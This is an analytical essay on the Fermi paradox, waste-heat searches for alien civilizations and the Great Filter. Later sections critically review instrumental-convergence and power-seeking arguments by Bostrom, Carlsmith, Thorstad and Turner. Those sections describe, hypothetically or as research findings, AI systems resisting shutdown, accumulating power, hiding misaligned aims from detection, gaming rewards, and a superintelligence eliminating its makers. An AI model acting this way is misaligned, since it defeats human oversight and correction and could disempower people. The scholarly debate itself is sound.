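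That tolerance depends on the colony running out of stars to settle. If ten new stars drift into range every 100,000 years, an expansionist colony that lasts a million years can settle a hundred, so expansion can continue indefinitely if more than 1% of colonies are expansionist. If such colonies last a hundred million years, the threshold falls to 0.01%. The explanation also requires that colonies founded by expansionists be no more expansionist than others. Hanson would expect the opposite, because lineages that keep founding colonies come to outnumber those that stop. A single long-lived lineage that passes on its tendency to expand is therefore enough to defeat the percolation explanation, even though a few scattered exceptions are not.

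Perhaps travellers reached the Solar System but didn't stay. Wright and colleagues consider this the most likely flaw in Hart's argument, because it requires restraint only from the civilizations that visited one ordinary star. The rest of the Galaxy could then be full of colonies. But if every galaxy with spacefaring life filled with colonies, astronomers might be able to see the effect in other galaxies.

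### Perhaps one cause restrains everyone

A common cause could keep civilizations at home even if their temperaments differ. Self-destruction is the best-known candidate, on the theory that any technology capable of reaching the stars can also end a civilization. Wright and colleagues reply that the danger is greatest while everyone lives on one planet. A self-sufficient colony can survive the disaster and resettle the home world, and colonies around other stars can survive even a war that destroys a whole planetary system. Self-destruction therefore explains the absence of aliens only if almost every civilization destroys itself before it founds a lasting colony.

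In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) propose a limit on growth instead. Resources are finite, so a civilization that grows exponentially must eventually slow down or collapse. Civilizations that slow down may not have reached us yet, and those that collapsed may have left no trace that we have noticed. The proposal allows civilizations to vary a good deal. They can grow slowly from the start, slow down later, or collapse at the scale of a planet or even the whole Galaxy. Their evidence comes from human societies, including the decline of Easter Island and the slow-growing !Kung San of the Kalahari.

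This explanation fails if even one civilization expands quickly, fills the Galaxy and then settles into a sustainable way of life. Haqq-Misra and Baum admit that this is possible in principle, but reply that the absence of a galactic civilization suggests it hasn't happened. That may be true, but they set out to explain that absence, so they can't also use it as evidence that no civilization has done this.

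Slow growth isn't much of a barrier either. If every colony founds one more every 10,000 years, the number of colonies grows by only 0.007% a year. If travel took no time, it would still pass a hundred billion after 37 doublings, or 370,000 years. The main limit on such a civilization's spread is travel time, and we have seen that even very slow ships can cross the Galaxy within a billion years. Wright and colleagues also note that a sustainable civilization lasts longer, giving it more time to launch ships. Against the collapse half of the proposal, they ask why a disaster in one system would bring down colonies many light-years away that barely communicate with it. It is plausible that no single planet can grow forever, but this doesn't imply that no planet will ever send out a ship.

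Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers a "mundane" explanation, in which all civilizations reach a technological plateau not far above our own. They never build anything large enough for us to see from afar, and perhaps 100,000 of them exist in the Galaxy today. If the laws of physics set the plateau, no civilization can exceed it, whatever its biology or politics. But the evidence for a plateau is limited, because all of it comes from a few decades in the history of one species. Corbet cites slowing progress in computer chips, a decline in how disruptive scientific papers are, and falling energy use per person in the United States since 1979.

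Even if technology does plateau, not everyone would have to stay at home, since Corbet accepts that near-future technology could send probes to other stars. To explain why no probes have filled the Galaxy, Corbet suggests that civilizations get bored. After meeting perhaps a hundred others at the same level, they decide that another encounter isn't worth the risk of their self-replicating probes turning dangerous. In Corbet's rough model, with 100,000 civilizations in the Galaxy, each explores about 0.1% of it and then stops. Corbet says the weakest link in the argument may be its requirement that no civilization wants to send such probes.

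The explanation looks weak. Corbet's example probes expand at a thousandth of the speed of light, so a civilization that never got bored could cross the Galaxy in about 110 million years, or roughly 1% of the Galaxy's age. For 100,000 independent civilizations to have a 95% chance of all giving up, fewer than one in about two million could be persistent. The plateau would rule out huge engineering projects for every civilization, but the absence of probes still depends on all of them losing interest, so a single persistent civilization would make that part of the explanation fail.

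Artificial intelligence could also cause civilizations to behave alike. In 2026 the astronomer Sergei Popov suggested that civilizations will delegate their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in galactic expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that cares about preserving life or knowledge has a good reason to keep backups around other stars, since a single planetary system can be destroyed. Sending the backups would also take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in about half a day.

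Ivliev therefore rejects universal restraint. Once a civilization can run self-extending industry in space without much help from its biological founders, expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that not every such civilization would refuse it. Since nobody seems to have reached us, Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilization of this kind ever arose close enough to do so. This "quiet expansion filter" is compatible with civilizations having any goals, but it requires some obstacle to stop all those within reach before they can build such industry. One old civilization that did build it would probably refute the explanation, unless its probes were too small or too few for us to have noticed.

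Ivliev expects successful expansion to be hard to see, with small probes and little waste heat. This prediction about typical expanders can hold despite some exceptions. But the argument that the Galaxy is already full of quiet expanders requires every one of them to be quiet. Ivliev considers absence the likelier explanation because it doesn't require perfect secrecy or coordination.

The common cause could also be one civilization that enforces restraint on all the others. Hanson describes how this might work if faster-than-light travel were possible. The first civilization to expand might happen to have a strong central government that wants the universe to look natural, and it could spread quickly enough to impose that preference on all latecomers. Universal restraint would then depend on the unusual preference of one powerful civilization, and the others could vary freely. Without faster-than-light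 travel, enforcers would often arrive thousands of years late. Hanson thinks the vast majority of civilizations would then have to share the conservationist preference, so Hart's objection would apply again.

### What searches for waste heat have found

Hart complained that nobody had proposed a scientific test for any sociological explanation. Astronomers have since found a partial test. A civilization that uses a lot of energy must get rid of a lot of heat, whatever its motives. If it surrounded many of its stars with swarms of solar collectors, known as *Dyson spheres*, its galaxy would look dimmer in visible light and glow in the infrared. Wright and colleagues point out that every other galaxy is almost an independent trial of Hart's argument. If spacefaring life spreads as quickly as Hart thought, nearly every galaxy should be either empty of it or full of it.

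Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used NASA's WISE satellite to look for unusually strong infrared light from about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could have been turning more than 50% into waste heat, but dust warmed by young stars produces a similar glow, so these percentages are upper limits and not likely detections. If the search would have caught every galaxy above 85%, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.003% on the share of such galaxies.

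Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, looked for much smaller amounts. They calculated the most waste heat each of 19,617 galaxies could be emitting if all its infrared light in the relevant bands were artificial. The typical limit was between 1.7% and 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours, depending on the heat's temperature. Using the rule of three, they concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies emit waste heat at about room temperature equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

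The 0.016% figure is too strong. The sample size in the formula includes only galaxies too faint in the infrared to be producing that much waste heat, so a galaxy that did produce it would be dropped from the count instead of appearing as an exception. About 18,600 galaxies were faint enough, which leaves roughly 1,000, or 5% of the sample, that brightness alone can't rule out. Huang and colleagues had also removed galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or a black hole swallowing gas, and they acknowledge that a real alien host could have similar colours. The limits barely changed when they skipped this step, but that isn't reassuring, since the formula would have left out a bright host anyway.

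Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies but in far more detail. They fitted each galaxy's light in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, and tested whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. This helps because a swarm of them must dim the starlight by as much as it adds in the infrared. They tested the method on 1,419 artificial cases, with swarms capturing from none to half of the starlight. In galaxies that had mostly stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of it.

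None of the 129 real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. For the quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight captured by a swarm was below 0.3%. The result for galaxies in general is much looser because the sample is small, and up to 2.6% of them could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

All of these searches would miss a civilization that settled every star in its galaxy but used little energy. Even the most sensitive of these limits would usually allow a civilization to use 0.1% of its galaxy's starlight, which in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars is the full output of a hundred million average stars. The searches also could not detect small probes of the kind Ivliev describes. The searches for warm swarms would also miss a civilization whose waste heat was much colder. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search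 of about three million galaxies by Brian Lacki. It found none emitting only very cold waste heat, but it could detect only galaxies that were completely enclosed.

The searches count against the idea that civilizations are common, spread through their galaxies and usually capture much of the starlight. They also make purely behavioural explanations harder to defend. A shared dislike of expansion has to cover only one galaxy's civilizations to explain why nobody has settled Earth, but it must also cover those in all of Griffith and colleagues' 100,000 galaxies to explain why none has had most of its starlight captured. With ten civilizations per galaxy, that is a million civilizations. If they chose independently, fewer than one in 19 million could be both inclined and able to build on that scale. A physical obstacle to such construction, or the extreme rarity of spacefaring life, would explain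 the same result without needing any agreement among civilizations.

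## What the absence of aliens implies for humanity's survival

Some writers use the empty sky to predict humanity's own future. The argument comes from Hanson, whose *Great Filter* is whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilization. Hanson lists nine steps along the way:

1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that copy themselves, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
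4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. A civilization like ours
9. Expansion across the universe

The part of the universe we can see has about a billion trillion stars, and as far as anyone knows, none has produced a civilization that colonized space, the ninth and last step in Hanson's list. Yet biologists have a plausible story for each early step, and it seems plausible that our descendants will manage the last one. Hanson concludes that at least one of these stories is wrong and that some step is far harder than it looks. Several moderately hard steps could also explain the absence of aliens. If one candidate in a hundred passed each of eleven steps, only one in ten billion trillion would pass them all.

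### Early and late filters

If the hard steps are ones our ancestors have already taken, the filter is *early* and we were lucky. If they lie between us and step 9, the filter is *late*, which means that almost every civilization that reaches our stage fails to expand, and we have no obvious reason to expect to do better.

Hanson therefore thinks finding alien life would be bad news. If simple cells had evolved independently on Mars, the first few steps would have to be fairly easy, which would leave more of the filter for later. We would learn little from cells that had travelled between Mars and Earth. A radio signal would be worse, because it would show that others had got as far as we have.

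Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this reasoning with three unknown chances: that a planet develops primitive life, that primitive life leads to a civilization like ours, and that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. If the three are independent, finding primitive life on one planet lowers our estimate of the third. But they may be linked, because some universes may be more favorable to complexity than others. When Verendel and Häggström made all three chances equal, finding life became good news for humanity's survival. They consider that assumption too extreme, but a slightly looser version gave the same result.

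Biologists disagree about which early steps, if any, were hard. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes the genetic code and symbolic language, while *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes that our evolution required several very improbable steps. If no early step was hard, the absence of aliens would still need an explanation, and by Hanson's reasoning our prospects would look worse.

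A civilization can survive without expanding, however. Hanson points out that if travel between stars is practically impossible, humanity could survive for a very long time without leaving the Solar System.

### How reliably civilizations would have to fail

A late filter can explain the silence only if almost no civilizations get through it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) remarks that if only 99% of other civilizations destroyed themselves, this would barely help explain it. Of the 10,000 civilizations that Hart's optimists expected, a hundred would be left. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million survives our stage, and notes that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained.

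A risk can be very likely to kill us and still leave far too many other civilizations alive to explain why we see no aliens. The absence of aliens is therefore a poor measure of the danger we face.

It is hard to think of a danger that would reliably destroy nearly every civilization. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) names gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in space, as possibly the closest known candidate. It suggests that there may be no single filter, only the accumulated risk of living in a dangerous universe. Suppose a civilization needs 100,000 years to spread beyond the reach of any one disaster, and runs a 1% risk of destruction each century until then. Its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 23,000, so out of 10,000 such civilizations, probably none would survive.

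That result holds only if no civilization is much safer than average. If just ten of the 10,000 had a risk of 0.1% per century, each would have a 37% chance of surviving, and on average between three and four would survive. Accumulated risk mostly eliminates reckless civilizations, so it explains the absence of aliens only if even the most careful civilizations run high risks.

### What other civilizations' failures say about us

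Suppose n civilizations reached our stage before us and all failed, and that every civilization, including ours, has the same unknown chance of success, q. If we start by treating every value of q as equally likely, as Laplace did, then after n failures the probability density of q is (n + 1)(1 − q)^n. Its mean, 1/(n + 2), is our own expected chance of success. That chance is 50% if there were no earlier civilizations, about 8% after ten failures, and about 1% after a hundred.

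The pessimism therefore depends on n, the number of alien civilizations, and nobody has ever observed a failed one. In this model, the silence is evidence against a large n, because a hundred civilizations would all fail only one time in 101. If n = 0 and n = 100 seemed equally likely beforehand, the silence makes n = 0 about 99% likely, and our expected chance of survival is 49.5%.

However, the 50% is just the average of the starting distribution, not a forecast, and another starting distribution gives a very different figure. Verendel and Häggström also tried one that gives equal probability to each power of ten between 10^−100 and 1. Its average is only 0.4%, so someone who starts there is pessimistic about humanity before considering aliens. They will hardly be surprised that a hundred civilizations failed, and they learn almost nothing about n from the silence.

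The formula also requires all civilizations to have the same chance. Suppose they come in several kinds, each with an unknown chance independent of the others, and only three of the hundred failures were of our kind. The other 97 are then no evidence about our chance, and its expected value is 1/5.

Variety among civilizations doesn't always help us this much. If civilizations differ but we have no idea which kind we are, our expected chance of survival is just the average for all of them, and a hundred failures lower that average as before. If a hundred very different civilizations had all failed, we should also suspect a common cause that could reach us. But even a modest possibility that we are different can raise our expected chance considerably. If we are 90% sure that our chance is the same as everyone else's, and otherwise know nothing about it, a hundred failures leave us with an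 expected chance of about 6% instead of 1%. Further failures could never bring it below 5%.

### Ranges in place of best guesses

Most people who expect a crowded Galaxy rely on some version of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of those planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, the share of intelligent civilizations that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

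Sandberg and colleagues object to using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, each of nine factors could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect a hundred civilizations, and the chance of none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors sometimes have low values at once.

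The blog Slate Star Codex gives a simpler example of the same point. If God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor in the Drake equation from other researchers' published estimates, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Using their own ranges raised that chance to 52% and gave a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With these ranges, the mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

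All these figures leave out the silence, and including it raises them by an amount that depends on the evidence used. Finding nothing around 1,000 nearby stars raises them only to 53% and 39%, while the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy raises them to 99.6% and 85%. In the settlement case, the median share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of about 10^37, but the median lifetime of a civilization hardly changes. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence is no reason for pessimism about human survival. If they are right, n is probably zero or close to it.

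### Objections to the ranges

Most of the result comes from one factor, the rate at which life starts. Sandberg and colleagues assume a median of about once per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They justify this wide range partly by analogy with protein folding, where a blind search through the possible shapes would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. But real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them, and the chemistry that led to the first life may also have had shortcuts.

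The chance that we are alone depends heavily on how wide a range we assume for the share of habitable planets that develop life. If we narrow it to between 1% and 100%, with each power of ten equally likely, and leave the other ranges as they are, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls to about 20%, and being alone in the observable universe becomes practically impossible.

The usual evidence for a minimum as high as 1% is that life appeared early in Earth's history. Hanson explains why this evidence is weaker than it looks by imagining a person who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person almost always runs out of time, but in the rare cases where all five locks open, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Likewise, if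 intelligent life has to appear before a planet becomes uninhabitable, anyone who is there to study the fossils will find that life began fairly early, however unlikely it was to begin.

I find the objection to the later factors harder to answer.

The ranges assume that at least 1% of intelligent civilizations become detectable and stay detectable for at least a century. This leaves little room for a severe late filter, so the conclusion that the filter is early follows partly from the assumption. Sandberg and colleagues accept that the conclusion could change if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Brian Lacki shows how one might allow for that uncertainty, using a starting distribution that gives extremely small chances of spreading into space as much weight as extremely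 small chances of life.

If life has to begin with the chance assembly of one long molecule, its probability could easily be below 10^−50. The chance that a civilization spreads through space could be that small only if civilizations with different biology, politics and goals all failed with the same reliability. This difference makes an early filter more plausible, but it doesn't justify a firm minimum of 1% for the chance of spreading.

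In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) reaches the opposite conclusion from Sandberg and colleagues without counting any failed civilizations. Grace uses the *self-indication assumption*, which gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers. Suppose one civilization reaches our stage in an early-filter world and a million do in a late-filter world, and both worlds look equally silent. The assumption then multiplies the odds of the late filter by a million.

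Verendel and Häggström instead treat our existence as no evidence either way, since all observers will find that they have evolved, but they regard the question as unsettled. Grace's rule is awkward too, because it favours any theory on which the universe is full of observers, even before anyone has tested the theory.

### Artificial intelligence as the filter

Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that civilizations develop artificial superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and that almost all of them collapse as a result. Rival groups might start a nuclear war with AI weapons, or a superintelligence might eliminate its makers. Garrett estimates that a technical civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years. Even with optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, only one or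 two civilizations would then be broadcasting in the Galaxy at any time.

The absence of radio signals needs little explanation. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that a signal would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have detected one. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance was below 42%, and it was below 6% if planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce a civilization. Their model doesn't cover settlement, which could have left traces here long before anyone built a radio telescope.

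The lack of settlement is much harder for Garrett's proposal to explain. The same optimistic values imply that a new civilization appears in the Galaxy every century, or ten million in the last billion years. For a 95% chance that none ever spread, each one's chance of spreading must be below one in 195 million. Garrett says all technical civilizations will probably misjudge the effects of AI badly. But some might develop it slowly, settle other planets first, or just be lucky.

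A further problem, raised in a 2024 article on the website Centauri Dreams, is why we don't see the machines that replace their makers. Garrett accepts that such machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and infers from their absence that something stops them too. A nuclear war might destroy both a civilization and its AI, but a superintelligence that deliberately removed its makers would presumably survive. To explain why we see none, every such AI would have to collapse or stay at home, the same kind of near-universal claim that Hart rejected for biological civilizations.

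The filter's timing also matters. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that a filter can't explain the silence if it comes after a civilization has built self-replicating probes, because the probes can carry on even if the civilization is gone. Ivliev, whose proposed filter comes before self-sustaining industry in space, accepts that AI may destroy some civilizations before they reach that point.

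None of this shows that AI is safe. An AI that kills its makers and then expands is a poor explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilizations. But if no other civilization has reached our stage, we would see no signs of them however dangerous AI is.

### Falling birth rates as the filter

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a filter in which intelligent species stop having enough children to sustain their populations. Dougan gives four causes: a species at the top of its food chain needs fewer offspring, medicine keeps more of them alive, contraception makes parenthood a choice, and a comfortable life offers attractive alternatives. On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population. Dougan expects the figure to level off at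 about 1.35, which would leave fewer than 10,000 people soon after the year 3000.

This forecast extends a few decades of data over many centuries. It also treats humanity as one population, although Dougan's own figures range from 1.0 births per woman in China to 4.5 in Nigeria. If communities totalling ten million people kept growing by 1% a year, they would number ten billion after about 700 years, whatever happened to everyone else. They would have to keep most of their children in the community and resist the pressures that lower birth rates elsewhere, but only a few groups need to manage it. Falling birth rates could explain the absence of aliens only if every group in every intelligent species failed to keep growing.

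Dougan recognises that machines could spread even if their makers died out, but answers that machines will never become conscious, will remain tools, and will stop working when nobody is left to need them. This answer depends on the near-universal claim that every machine built by every extinct civilization stops before it spreads.

A probe that can repair and copy itself needs only instructions and materials, not consciousness, to spread through the Galaxy. It could keep following those instructions long after everyone who wrote them had died. A single dying species that left such probes running could fill the Galaxy with them, and a species whose machines already did most of its work would be well placed to build them. Dougan also argues that machines can't become conscious because we would otherwise see them colonizing the universe, but this uses the absence of aliens as evidence for part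 of Dougan's explanation of that absence.

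## Instrumental convergence: what is useful for most goals and what most agents will do

The usual worry about advanced AI is that it will keep itself running and gather resources whether or not anyone wants it to, whereas Dougan expects machines to stop when nobody needs them. The main reason for the usual worry is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into its standard form in 2012.

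Bostrom starts from the idea that a highly intelligent agent could want anything at all, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. Whatever it wants, it will probably get more of it if nobody switches it off or changes its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reports that Omohundro and Bostrom both conclude that, even if we know nothing about an agent's ultimate aims, we should expect it to want to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Later writers often group these together as forms of power.

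### "Wide range", "many" and "some"

Bostrom argues that certain means would improve the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's 2014 book uses "a broad spectrum" of agents instead of "many". None of these phrases specifies a proportion, and "a wide range" is more about variety than numbers. For example, left-handed people work in a wide range of jobs, though only about one person in ten is left-handed.

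The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the thesis into an argument that AI could end human control of the future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises, which concern what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
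4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

In Carlsmith's own version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The fourth is about "some" systems, meaning at least one, so the argument doesn't require nearly every capable AI system to seek power, and one harmless system wouldn't refute it. Whether a few power-seeking systems could make the fifth premise true is a separate question.

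The third premise does involve a claim about nearly all goals. According to Thorstad, people defend it partly by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Suppose that 5% of useful goals give an AI system no reason to seek power. If developers can recognise those goals and reliably instil them, they can give every system one of them, and the other 95% won't matter. So the premise holds only if almost no useful goals are harmless or developers can't reliably choose the harmless ones.

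Some versions of the thesis go further than Bostrom's. Thorstad quotes one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, in which survival and resources are useful for "almost any final goal". *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the thesis to all sufficiently capable agents that pursue goals, but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction.

Bostrom also argues, with many hedges, that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. If the first such system determines what happens to everyone else, this is a prediction about a single agent. It could hold even if 30% or 40% of such systems were exceptions, because "default" only has to mean "more likely than not". So the objection that the argument needs nearly all agents to behave alike applies to some versions, but not to Bostrom's or Carlsmith's.

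### From what would help to what agents will do

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power and a few other things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

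The first claim is about goals and is fairly easy to defend, although *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that its defenders still need to explain what it means to promote a goal.

The second claim is about what most agents will do, and agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire. The money might help, but earning it would take too much time and the attempt might fail.

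Gallow also warns about the phrase "will be incentivised". It can mean that power would be useful to an AI system that had it, or that trying to get power would be rational. The first is easier to show, but we need the second to predict what the system will do.

One reply is that gaining power would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, and Bostrom's starting point was that we can't infer those from its intelligence. But this answer doesn't address the other half of the reply, which is that a more capable agent is more likely to succeed when it tries to gain power, whatever it wants.

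The third claim is also about how far agents will pursue power. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild way of pursuing power. Far fewer people would do serious harm for money, and very few try to rule the world, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing. If every AI system pursued resources to some extent, the second claim would be true without exception, but the third could still be false of all of them.

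Thorstad says the argument from power-seeking needs the third claim. That seems slightly too demanding given Carlsmith's wording, since the fourth premise requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power on a large scale, and those could all be of one unusual kind. But if only an unusual kind of system would go that far, the usefulness of power for most goals no longer explains why anybody will build one. The argument then needs separate evidence about the systems that developers produce.

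### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad calls one argument for the third claim the *argument from misalignment*. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad objects that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, and developers could easily build many like it. But such a system has no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. The second premise is plausible only for far more seriously misaligned systems, which care much too little about the harm of disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that achieving it would outweigh that harm.

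There is plenty of evidence for milder misalignment. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to misread what people want.

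The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. When Thorstad suggested this plan to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

This is weak evidence about what AI systems will do. It shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described one, but it doesn't show how the model would behave with a goal and the means to pursue it. Even as a test of refusals, a single case without an exception is consistent with an exception rate as high as 95%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Thorstad also accepts that some misalignment will escape detection, partly because a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have a reason to hide that aim.

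But Thorstad is arguing only that nobody has yet established the third claim, and the green tea example is enough for that. The tomato and key examples show that training often goes slightly wrong, but not how often it goes wrong on the scale the argument needs.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to replace "a wide range of goals" with something they can count. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They then ask what happens when the rewards are shuffled between states.

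*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so going right is best in two thirds of cases.

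The same reasoning works for larger numbers of outcomes. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to k others, all with different rewards. Each outcome gets the highest reward in an equal share of the shufflings, so staying on is best in k/(k + 1) of them. That is two thirds if k is 2, and 99% if k is 99.

The general theorem applies when the options that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of those that another leaves open. It guarantees only that at least as many shufflings favour the first action as the second, which can be a bare majority or even a tie. Turner and colleagues asked whether more copies would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved that they can. If every shuffling that favours shutdown corresponds to n different shufflings that favour staying on, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many favour staying on.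 "Most reward functions" can therefore mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

In this work, *power* means how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

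An agent can be optimal without seeking power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

Thorstad objects that the theorems show only that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, not that they will disempower humanity. An agent with more power in this technical sense is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

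### What counts as one outcome

For a 95% chance that a thousand agents with independently shuffled rewards would all prefer to stay on, k would have to be about 19,500. That is easy to achieve in a formal model. A panel of fifteen light switches has 32,768 possible settings. If an agent that stays on can choose any of them, and we count each as a separate outcome, staying on is best in 99.997% of shufflings. But if the agent can also set the switches just before it shuts down, shutdown has 32,768 outcomes too, and staying on is no longer best in most shufflings, even though nothing important about the agent or its situation has changed.

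Turner and colleagues mention a similar consequence of their own result. A robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will tend not to idle permanently at the centre of a room, because that is only one of many places where it could end up. The same theorem predicts that it will avoid shutdown. Both predictions come from comparing one outcome with many, and the same reasoning would apply to any other single outcome.

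Thorstad develops this into an objection called the *Dreamland Problem*, which replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and the outside world offers 99 outcomes, Dreamland is best in about 99% of shufflings. The same theorem that predicted agents would resist shutdown therefore predicts that they will enter Dreamland and do harmless things forever.

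If this prediction were right, we could easily make dangerous AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. The more natural response is that an intelligent agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this response, but points out that it gives up the method of counting. If 9,900 dream states can count as one, we need a reason to count the outcomes of staying on separately.

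People build AI systems to affect the world, so the systems' goals will probably concern things like sales, buildings or diseases, which an agent can't influence once it has shut down. That is a fairly good reason to find resistance to shutdown more plausible than retirement to Dreamland. But this argument depends on which goals people are likely to give AI systems, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

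### Whether training resembles shuffling

Even if everyone agreed on how to count outcomes, the share of possible reward functions that favour a behaviour is not the share of agents that will behave that way. Thorstad compares someone who helps an old lady across the street with someone who robs her. Swapping the values that the first person places on helping and robbing would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the person's values so that they favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

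Turner and colleagues recognise the problem. They give every shuffling equal weight, but note in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses the term "designer neutrality" for the theorems' omission of these efforts, and argues that a result which ignores all human judgment shows at most that designers should use judgment.

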